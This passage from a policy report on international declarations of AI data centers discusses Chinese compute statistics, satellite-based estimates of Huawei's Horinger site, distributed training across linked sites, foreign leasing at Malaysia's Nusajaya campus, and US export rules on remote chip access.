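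The central government also collects information on individual facilities. CCPIT reports that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 of them at the end of 2025, and that by July 2026 the monitored facilities had 1,450 EFLOPS, or 59 percent of the total. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) adds that the industry ministry claims to monitor computing power nationwide. China could therefore probably draft a declaration faster than the United States, which revoked its reporting requirement for large clusters in 2025. But a platform that tracks available computing may not record who owns or uses the chips, and military facilities may not report to it.

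### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a cluster beyond its name. Epoch AI reconstructed the site's history mainly from satellite images, seven of them at high resolution. Of the site's three zones, the West and South zones have enough cooling for AI chips, but the North Zone does not.

| Date | Event | IT power so far | Computing capacity so far | Main evidence |
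|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 | Official ceremony |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 still lacks some cooling towers | 0 | 0 | Satellite image |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e | Fans turning |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e | Fans turning, parked cars |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | Fans turning |
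| December 22, 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 operating | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e | Local government notice |
| February 17, 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 operating | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e | Construction times of similar buildings |

The construction history is the most certain part. In March 2026, for example, Epoch AI saw water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers and a crane over Building 4, and concluded that Building 1 was still working and Building 4 was not yet at full capacity. Two months later, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operating, with the same uncertainty as at Abilene.

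A local government announcement reported that the developer of Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing, a formal step between construction and use, around September 23, 2026. Images had already shown the structure complete by June 7. Epoch AI added three months to the filing date for installing the servers, so its December date depends on an assumption about work that satellites cannot see. A rival would have found the building without the announcement, but the announcement confirmed that it was close to opening.

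The power figures come partly from the cooling model, so they are subject to the errors already described. The computing figures need two further assumptions. The first is Epoch AI's assumption that the operating buildings contain Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, based on what was available when the buildings opened. The second is the 76 percent rack occupancy mentioned earlier.

That percentage is an average for a whole district, including ordinary data centers and other companies' halls, so Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. The same method would give about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000 if every rack were full, but only 36,000 to 44,000 at an occupancy of 34 to 41 percent, the range reported for three other clusters.

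The chip assumption matters even more for Building 6, which is still under construction and can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. On Epoch AI's figures, it would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 274 per megawatt, compared with roughly 480 for Building 5. An analyst who expected each new building to do more computing per megawatt would greatly overestimate Building 6's capacity.

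Only one official number can be compared with the estimate. In a June 2026 newspaper article on the website of China's statistics bureau, 廉 (2026) reported that Hohhot had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of computing, 96 percent of it for AI. If these are 16-bit operations, the city had about 121,000 H100e for AI. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei at that time was 41,000 H100e, about a third of that. This share is plausible for one large company in the city, but half or twice as much would be too.

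*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI on November 6, 2026, estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The gap in IT power is smaller, with Horinger's 170 MW equal to 18 percent of the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in June.

### Empty racks and scarce chips

Horinger's reported occupancy is high by the standards of the western clusters. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association, which found in May 2025 that only 34 to 41 percent of racks at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were in use. A 2021 government plan had aimed for 60 percent. The association blamed overbuilding, incompatible software and the high cost of sending data across the country, and found that many western sites were storing data instead of computing. Some local governments had built data centers for the subsidies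 without a clear idea of who would use them.

Official researchers acknowledge the problem more cautiously. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, notes that the load on AI computing centers varies widely and singles out those built by local governments or state-owned investment companies. On a visit to Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in October 2026, President Xi Jinping praised the computing industry but warned against disorderly expansion, Ginger River Review reports.

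Yet Chinese companies also complain that they can't get enough computing. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in the interview with 杨 that the company had long been short of it. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3 percent in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough AI chips. The two accounts are compatible because China had plenty of halls in places where few customers wanted them, but too few advanced chips to put in them. New halls were therefore weak evidence of new AI computing.

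Nationally, too, most racks probably held ordinary servers or nothing at all at the end of 2025. China then had 13.73 million "standard racks", a statistical unit that by Chinese convention means 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, which is enough for about 34 GW. The 1.6 million H100e in the official total would need only 3 to 6 GW at the power per H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's sites at Wuhu and Horinger.

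Rack occupancy measures how much of the space has equipment in it, so a rack full of idle AI chips counts as occupied. Some operators say they are now using their chips better. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, quotes an executive at a computing center in Zhengzhou who says that sharing work between centers raised the centers' use from less than 50 percent to full load. This is a company's claim about its own service, given without any explanation of how use was measured, and no large group of computers runs at full load all the time.

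Because so many halls are empty, China's AI program could look far larger than it is if China declared only rated load. If it declared only installed equipment, a rival would not know how much room it had to add chips without new construction. Declaring both figures for each building would solve both problems.

### Chinese records that foreigners can read

Foreign readers can still find a good deal of material from China online, though it is scattered and mostly in Chinese. National agencies publish annual reports and totals, local governments publish plans, companies advertise finished buildings, and trade sites compile project filings. Seetao's *In 2026, the total investment in eleven major projects exceeded 4 billion* (2026), for example, lists eleven data center and computing projects that developers had registered with the authorities, with a combined value of about 4.06 billion yuan.

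Energy inspections are a less obvious source of information about data centers. In *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announces checks on the city's large energy users and refers to attached lists of the organizations to be inspected. One list covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW, so it could include sites well below the 10 MW at which satellite searches have been reliable. If other cities publish similar lists, analysts could use them to find data centers that look like ordinary buildings from above. The lists are unlikely to distinguish AI chips from other equipment, because the inspections are about energy use.

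Announcements require more careful reading than filings. Global Times reported that a campus of the energy company Envision in Ulanqab "officially entered operation" in August 2026 and gave its planned capacity as 2 GW, but did not report how much was running. At Horinger's ratio, 2 GW of IT power would support about 950,000 H100e, so counting all the planned capacity as running could add the equivalent of more than half of China's official total for 2025.

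Local officials also have reasons to report large figures. Hohhot offers 128 million yuan a year in support for computing and AI, and cities compete to attract data centers. A city's official total may include capacity that is only planned or that nobody has rented, which could lead a rival to overestimate China's computing. The usual worry in arms control is the opposite, that a state will understate what it has, for example by hiding a site.

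None of these records binds the government, and officials can withdraw a page at any time. Hanso cites many Chinese government pages through archived copies, which preserve the evidence if the originals disappear. The most useful details, such as the IT power of China Mobile's two buildings, are public because a company or local newspaper chose to publish them.

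## What does a list of sites miss when training is distributed?

Each entry in a declaration describes one site, but a developer can train a single model across several. A rival could know the location and size of every data center in a country and still misjudge the largest training run the country could carry out.

### Why developers keep chips together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. Usually, several groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, work on different parts of the batch, and average their gradients before any of them starts the next step.

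The groups therefore have to exchange a number for every parameter at every step. Communication has to be even faster when engineers split the calculations inside a layer of the model among several chips, which must respond to one another within microseconds. Placing whole layers at different sites is easier, because each site passes on only intermediate results. This takes tens of gigabits per second (Gbps), according to *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese white paper on training across data centers.

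Close coupling also makes a large cluster fragile, since one broken chip can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With conventional training, the cluster did useful work only 18 percent of the time, or 40 percent if it could drop the failed parts and continue. Splitting it into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another raised this to 86 percent. Developers thus have commercial reasons to loosen the coupling, whether or not their data centers must be declared to other states.

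### Exchanging updates less often

Google's DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) method lets each group of chips train alone for many steps. The groups start with the same copy of the model but use different data. After, say, 500 steps, each group calculates how far its parameters have moved. The system averages these movements, updates the shared model and sends it back to every group. If a parameter starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in one group and 0.52 in another, the average movement is 0.04, so the simplest update gives 0.54. DiLoCo also carries over part of the earlier movements, which works much better than plain averaging.

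Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion parameters, each step takes 10 seconds, and the sites send one 32-bit number per parameter:

10 billion × 32 bits = 320 gigabits per exchange

Exchange after every step: 320 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 32 Gbps

Exchange after 500 steps: 320 gigabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 0.064 Gbps

Over 100,000 steps, the data each site sends would fall from 4,000 terabytes to 8 terabytes, or to 2 terabytes if the sites sent 8-bit numbers.

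Exchanging updates less often can lower a model's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports only a small loss with 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight affected quality about as much as losing a third of the computing. With Google's newer version of the method, eight groups matched conventional training on text and image tests for models of up to 9 billion parameters, though the leading models are much larger. These results may not conflict, because test scores vary enough between runs to hide a modest loss, and Douillard and colleagues find that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

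### Large campuses joined by fiber

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) asked whether an American company could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single place could supply that much. They imagined data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants from Illinois to Georgia, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each plant had 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and the sites together would hold about 3.7 million AI chips.

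In Sevilla and Troynikov's design, the sites would exchange gradients after every batch, about once every five seconds, rather than rely on DiLoCo. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle than distance, since a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and would need links of 6 million Gbps, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, they estimate that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

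This is a calculation, and nobody has built such a network. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power, because links between sites can fail and need permits in several states.

All 23 sites would be easy to see from orbit and would appear on a list, but the largest would account for only 8 percent of the project. If a treaty limited each site to 1,000 MW, every site would comply, although the project would have ten times that power.

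Companies already distribute training on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reports that Google is also connecting its sites at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, about 24 kilometers from each other, with high-bandwidth fiber. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, a rule that groups buildings less than 10 kilometers apart would produce three entries of 237 MW each, and a reader might not realize that Google could use them as one 711 MW site. The fiber makes joint training possible but doesn't show that it has happened.

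Microsoft has described plans for a network that would train models across distant regions. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion for this kind of connection. Microsoft may not have confirmed that figure.

Two company tests give firmer numbers. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half near Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Nvidia reports that training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed that the same number of chips reached at one site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. Many data centers already have connections that fast.

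### China's Future Network Test Facility

China has a particular reason to link sites, because its advanced chips are scarce and scattered among many owners and cities. Its Future Network Test Facility, which began official operation in December 2025, is a research network for testing new ways to carry data, not a data center. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that the network covers 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical links.

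Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), a state newspaper's report from the opening, makes the boldest claim about the network, that computing sites 2,000 kilometers apart can reach 98 percent of the efficiency of one data center with the same computing power. The project's leader, Liu Yunjie, also said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters would take more than 500,000 rounds of about 16 seconds each. Without the network's guaranteed capacity, and with competing traffic, each round would take over 20 seconds longer.

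The times are consistent. At 16 seconds each, 500,000 rounds take about 93 days. Another 20 seconds per round would add 116 days, which fits Liu's remark that the delay would add months. At 98 percent efficiency, each round would lose only about 0.3 seconds to the distance. That is physically possible, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometers of fiber in about 10 milliseconds.

Whether the 98 percent figure is plausible depends on what the sites send each other. The guaranteed channel carried 50 Gbps in a data transfer test, according to the newspaper. Exchanging 100 billion gradients as 16-bit numbers over such a channel would take 32 seconds, twice as long as the round itself. But the white paper, whose main authors belong to the team behind the network, proposes placing different layers at different sites and sending the intermediate results while the chips keep working. The figure is plausible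 with that method.

The newspaper gives neither the method of measurement nor the number of chips, so the claim could describe a small experiment or a fairly large cluster. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. If each round covered 4 million tokens, about 380 H100 chips working at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak could finish it in 16 seconds. If each round covered 63 million tokens, the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, finishing in the same time would take almost 6,000 chips.

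In their white paper, 周 and colleagues call frontier training a game for a few players and aim their system at companies that adapt an existing model, usually with tens of chips. Another Chinese test, reported in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), was larger but covered less distance. It used 1,024 chips at two data centers 120 kilometers apart, with a performance loss of 3 percent.

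The opening demonstration also deserves some caution. The network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. The 1.6-hour transfer implies a speed of about 100 Gbps, which is fast for one user but only 1/60,000 of the capacity of each link in Sevilla and Troynikov's design. The 699-day figure implies an ordinary connection of less than 10 Mbps, slower than many homes have.

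### Many small sites

Linked campuses appear on the list, but a project made up of many small sites might not, because each site could fall below the reporting threshold. The sites could also be too small for satellites to detect reliably. If a state declared only a national total for such sites, a rival would learn their combined capacity but not where they were or whether they worked together.

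The best public evidence comes from groups that train models openly over the internet, using computers that volunteers or separate companies contribute. In December 2025, Epoch AI listed INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B as the largest completed or active efforts. Each used roughly a thousandth as much computing as the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, followed in 2026 and appears to be the largest by that measure as of late 2026. In December 2025, the network training it had about 1/300 of the effective computing speed of a frontier data center.

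Projects that train models over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but not one on the scale of today's leading models.

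The internet projects relied on volunteers, but a government could buy the chips, install them in buildings it controlled and connect them with private fiber. The projects' record is therefore a poor guide to what a state could do. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models training across many small sites and finds that large runs are feasible but less efficient than at a single site.

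Some of the work also needs little contact between sites. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems and learns from its best-scoring attempts. Separate sites can generate these attempts with copies of the model that are a few steps out of date. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 computers or clusters this way. Even a site with a slow connection could therefore contribute to a large project.

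### Declaring the links

States could add a field to each entry for dedicated connections to other data centers, giving each connection's endpoints, owner and capacity. This would show that the 23 sites in Sevilla and Troynikov's network, which would otherwise look separate on the list, belong to a single project.

Outsiders could check only part of what was declared about links between sites. Building permits or images of trenches might show that a company was laying cable, but not how many fibers the cable contained or what equipment was at its ends. A company could also avoid new construction by leasing fiber already in the ground. A declared link would not prove joint training, because companies also use these connections for backups and customers' data.

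Low-communication methods make declaring links even less effective. If states had to declare links above 1,000 Gbps, the 23-site network would be far over the threshold, but the links in Google's four-region test would fall below it by a factor of at least 200. Lowering the threshold to 2 Gbps would also cover a great many ordinary business connections. Declaring links is therefore most useful for large campuses that exchange gradients after every step.

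### Adding up capacity by owner

A rival can add up each chip owner's declared capacity without knowing how the sites are linked. If one company owned the chips at all 23 sites, its total would be 10 GW whether or not the sites were connected. The same method would count Google's three sites together. States that wanted to limit project size could apply the limit to each owner's total instead of to each building, which would remove the advantage of splitting a campus.

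The total computing capacity of an owner's sites is an upper limit on what the owner could devote to one training run. Cloud companies also use their sites to serve customers, and some sites may lack the connections needed for distributed training. Google has many data centers, so its total could greatly exceed the capacity of any actual training project.

An owner's total can also understate the capacity available to a project, because several owners can take part in it. The stated goal of the Chinese white paper is to combine chips that belong to different organizations. A rival should therefore also add up capacity by user, where the list identifies users. Grouping by "commercial AI developers" would not help, since that category could include dozens of competing companies.

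Training can also be spread across sites in several countries. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* examines how European countries could use separate clusters for joint frontier training, partly because utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one. Each country's list might be complete and still show only a fraction of such a project. The participating states would have to use the same names for owners and users so that others could add up the entries.

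### Tracking chips

A project spread over more buildings needs at least as many chips. If eight groups lose a third of their effective computing, the developer needs 50 percent more chips to finish the same training in the same time. RAND finds that joint training would ease Europe's power shortage but not its chip shortage. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that export controls would still matter if training became less centralized.

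Chip tracking is therefore the best remedy for a list that misses small sites. It would have to cover older chips too, because Google has trained models on a mix of chip generations with no clear loss of quality.

Even complete tracking would show only which chips could work together. Rahman warns that a regulator who found a small site might be unable to prove it was part of a larger training operation. A rival that used the list only for planning could assume the largest plausible combination of chips, but enforcing a limit on training runs would require evidence from the operators, such as records of the updates their sites exchanged.

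## Who declares a data center leased to a foreign user?

A rival state can add up a company's capacity only if some state has declared each site the company uses. When a site is abroad, it isn't obvious which state should declare it. The site can be in one country while its operator, chip owner and user are based in three others, and each government may know something about the site that the others don't.

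American companies already use data centers abroad this way. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian company, for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia. OpenAI also announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build a 1,000 MW cluster in Abu Dhabi and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A US list that covered only American soil would leave out all of this capacity.

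### Who owns and rents Nusajaya?

The Nusajaya campus is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives it 473 MW of IT power and about 584,000 H100e. Almost half of that power, 233 MW, is a projection for four buildings that still had construction work at their edges in April 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, so it has counted them as operating since October 2.

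The operator, DayOne, is the best-documented party. It describes itself as a Singapore company and calls Johor its largest market (DayOne, 2026). It began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data center company, and became independent in 2025. *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026) summarizes the prospectus for DayOne's planned stock listing, according to which GDS now holds 19.4 percent of the company, while the American investment firm Coatue and entities linked to another investor, Hillhouse, hold about 19.5 percent each.

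The prospectus also shows that one unnamed customer accounted for nearly 70 percent of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026. 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) says The Information identified this customer as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*, a Bloomberg report, also calls ByteDance the biggest customer. Oracle was the second-largest customer, with about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026.

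These shares are for the whole company, so they don't show who rents Nusajaya. DayOne had 962 MW in service in September 2026. If every megawatt earned the same revenue, customers other than ByteDance rented about 289 MW. Even if all of that were at Nusajaya, ByteDance would still rent the campus's other 184 MW. But if the four newest buildings weren't yet in service, Nusajaya had only 240 MW, and ByteDance might have rented none of it.

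The chip owner is even harder to identify, and Epoch AI lists it as unknown. DayOne's customers install their own servers, so the chips probably aren't DayOne's. Epoch AI estimates that they are Nvidia H100s and B300s. ByteDance would have needed an American license to buy these, so it is unlikely to own them if they arrived legally. ChinaTalk treats a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor as the largest uncertainty in its estimate of how much computing power Chinese users access abroad. If that cluster is at Nusajaya, the site has a Malaysian host, a Singaporean operator, an American chip owner and a Chinese user. This arrangement is plausible, but no public source seems to confirm it at Nusajaya.

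### A registry of data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a foreign company runs a country's data centers. In 2024, they used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, then searched manually where the tool found nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

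| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, if neither of these | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran relatively few but large projects. Their true share of the recorded investment could be from 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. The Chinese figures include sites inside China, where public information is scarce, and Richardson and colleagues think these figures are probably too low.

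Governments can claim legal authority over a data center because it stands on their territory or because one of their companies runs it. Richardson and colleagues combine the two. They take an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is on American soil and add the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

This figure is rough because it uses money as a proxy for computing capacity and includes unbuilt projects. It also measures where Washington could make a legal claim that the host state might contest.

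The registry counts a company as an "operator" if it runs the building or provides cloud services from it. At Nusajaya, that could mean DayOne, Oracle or both. Two states that used this definition in their declarations could therefore assign the same building to different countries without either making a mistake.

### Four rules applied to Nusajaya

Suppose Oracle owns all the chips at Nusajaya and ByteDance uses all of them. The table shows what would happen if only the United States and China exchanged lists.

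| Who must declare | State responsible | Result in a US-China exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Malaysia | Nobody declares the site |
| The operator's home state | Singapore | Nobody declares the site |
| The chip owner's home state | United States | 584,000 H100e on the American list, though a Chinese company uses them |
| The user's home state | China | 584,000 H100e on the Chinese list, though an American company controls the hardware |

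The host state is in the best position to describe the site, because it can require the operator to provide a site diagram and compare the diagram with permits and the grid connection. Malaysia may soon have more information about its data centers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

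But if only the host country had to declare a data center, much of what a rival wants to know would stay hidden. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, more than a third of the computing available to Chinese users is in other countries. China's declaration would omit all of it, even if it accurately listed every domestic site.

The chip owner's home state is the better choice to declare the data center if states want to know who could switch off or move the hardware, while the user's home state is better if they want to know whose AI models benefit. Neither government would know everything about the site. For example, China could ask ByteDance how much capacity it rents, but ByteDance might not know how many of the site's chillers are spare.

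A carelessly drafted rule could also lead states to count the campus more than once. If the rule required a declaration from "the operator's or chip owner's home state" and Singapore joined, Singapore and the United States would each declare Nusajaya, and its 473 MW would add 946 MW to the combined total. If all four states declared it, it would add 1,892 MW.

Even "home state" needs a definition. The United States looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Under that test, DayOne's home state would have been China while GDS controlled it. It now seems to be Singapore, because new investors reduced GDS's stake. A sale of shares can therefore move tens or hundreds of megawatts from one country's list to another's.

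A workable compromise would be for the host state to declare the physical site once and give it an identifier. The home states of the chip owner and the user would then declare, under that identifier, how much computing capacity their companies own or rent there. Anyone could total capacity by location, owner or user, but adding those totals together would count the same chips more than once. If the site were in Malaysia and Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, the United States and China, as the home states, would have to supply the site's coordinates.

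All the attachments would also need to measure the same thing. 杨 reports that ByteDance had reserved 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland by September 2026. Some of that capacity may not exist yet, so subtracting it from the installed capacity that the hosts declared would give a meaningless result.

### Missiles on allied territory

Arms control treaties had to assign responsibility for weapons based abroad. Under the INF Treaty, the United States, as the owner, declared its missiles at Greenham Common although the base was in England. Britain and the four other European countries that hosted American missiles signed a separate agreement with the United States to let Soviet inspectors in.

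This arrangement missed weapons that belonged to a third country. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The INF Treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so the West German ones were not on the list. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed this obstacle to the treaty by promising separately to scrap them. Divided ownership like this is common among data centers, though it was unusual for missiles.

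The revised CFE Treaty that members signed in 1999 comes closer to what a list of data centers would need. It gave each state a national ceiling for the ground equipment it owned anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling for the ground equipment on its soil, whoever owned it. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The revision never entered into force, so nobody knows how well counting equipment twice would have worked.

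The comparison fails mainly because the same government owns, operates and uses a stationed missile, while a data center can be rented to a foreign user. The British government also knew whose missiles it was hosting and, as an ally, wanted the treaty to succeed. Malaysia hosts American and Chinese customers for business reasons, may not know who is computing in a given hall, and would gain little from a treaty between the United States and China.

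### New users in the same building

DayOne's leases usually run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants pay whether or not they use the space. The users can change much faster. Many tenants are small cloud companies that install AI chips and rent them out over the internet. Such a company can give a group of chips to a different customer by changing who may log in. The building, servers and power connection stay the same, so a rival looking at the cooling fans would have no reason to suspect that the user had changed.

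Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that a single tenant, a unit of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, rented 18 MW of capacity from DayOne in Malaysia. The United States put Megaspeed and its units on a trade blacklist in November 2026 over allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. DayOne then told its lenders that it would end the contracts within 90 days.

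The article doesn't name the campus. If the halls held the mix of chips that Epoch AI estimates for Nusajaya, 18 MW would support about 22,000 H100e. Another company could take over the space, or even the servers, and the site would look the same from orbit. The public learned of the change because people familiar with the matter spoke to reporters.

### American and Chinese rules on remote access

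Until recently, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips without a license but apparently could rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that providing computing as a service was not an export. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips because of such rentals.

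Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center begins such service later, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that were already providing it on November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

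"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At Nusajaya's estimated ratio, the threshold is only about 0.6 MW, far too little for a satellite to distinguish within a 473 MW campus. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked sites.

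Separately, most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, though companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if certain reports are filed with BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. American firms' projects in the Gulf may therefore depend on who else takes part.

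The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. ByteDance reportedly reserved its 838 MW for video and e-commerce, so some of that capacity may be exempt. But the same chips could be used to train a language model a week later.

The rule is in force, but its future is uncertain. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority to control such services. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited them, and companies that relied on the earlier advice are likely to dispute that.

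China's instructions to its own companies are harder to establish, because regulators often give them privately. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That instruction concerned purchases for use in China. No published rule appears to settle whether Beijing now restricts the use of Nvidia hardware abroad, or on what terms. ByteDance's large reservations in September 2026 suggest that Beijing had not completely banned renting abroad.

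### What could customer records prove, and to whom?

Because satellites can't identify a user, states would have to rely on the records of cloud providers and landlords. The new American rule already encourages companies to keep such records. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to hold records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control those customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

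A contract and a payment record can show which company rented the capacity. Ownership records can identify that company's parent, and the provider's allocation logs can show how many chips the customer received and when. These amounts can be checked against the site's total. If a site has 100,000 H100e and the records account for 60,000 in use and 10,000 idle, the other 30,000 may be in use by a customer missing from the records. The records usually can't show what a customer computed, and if the customer resells the capacity, they may not identify the real user.

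Companies are unlikely to volunteer information about their foreign customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. But the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, as Richardson and colleagues note.

That would help each government learn about its own companies, but a rival has little reason to trust records another government selected. The exception is a contract between companies from the two rival states. If Oracle rents chips to ByteDance at Nusajaya, Washington can obtain Oracle's copy of the records and Beijing can obtain ByteDance's. Each government can then check the other's declaration against its own company's records, so neither could understate capacity without the other noticing.

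The Abu Dhabi cluster allows no such check, because OpenAI and Oracle are both American. China would have to rely on what the United States declared, or ask the Emirates for records they might have promised their American partners to keep confidential.

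## How should sites with both civilian and government users be declared?

A data center's user can be hard to identify even when every party is from the host state, because governments rent computing from companies that also serve other customers. A cloud company owns a large pool of servers and uses software to assign them to customers. On a single afternoon, the servers in one building might recommend products to online shoppers, train a model for an AI laboratory and sort intelligence reports for a defense ministry.

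The site's civilian and government customers share a substation, backup generators and a cooling plant, so a satellite image can't show how the operator divides the site among them.

### Separate buildings, reserved halls and shared machines

An operator can give a government customer its own building, its own hall in a shared building, or only an account on shared machines. A separate building may have an extra fence, a guarded entrance and no connection to the public internet. An observer could notice the fence and guards, but banks and AI companies also pay for these. A reserved hall is a locked room, with nothing distinctive on the outside of the building. On shared machines, only software and encryption separate the government's data from other customers' data, and the division can change every hour.

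The US Department of Defense's security rules for cloud services generally require more separation for more sensitive work. Public information can be kept on machines that the provider also rents to ordinary customers. More sensitive unclassified work generally needs hardware that only government customers use. Secret work needs infrastructure that handles only classified data and is run by cleared staff. The most sensitive work is therefore the most likely to have its own building, while routine government computing probably leaves no visible sign.

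### American contracts

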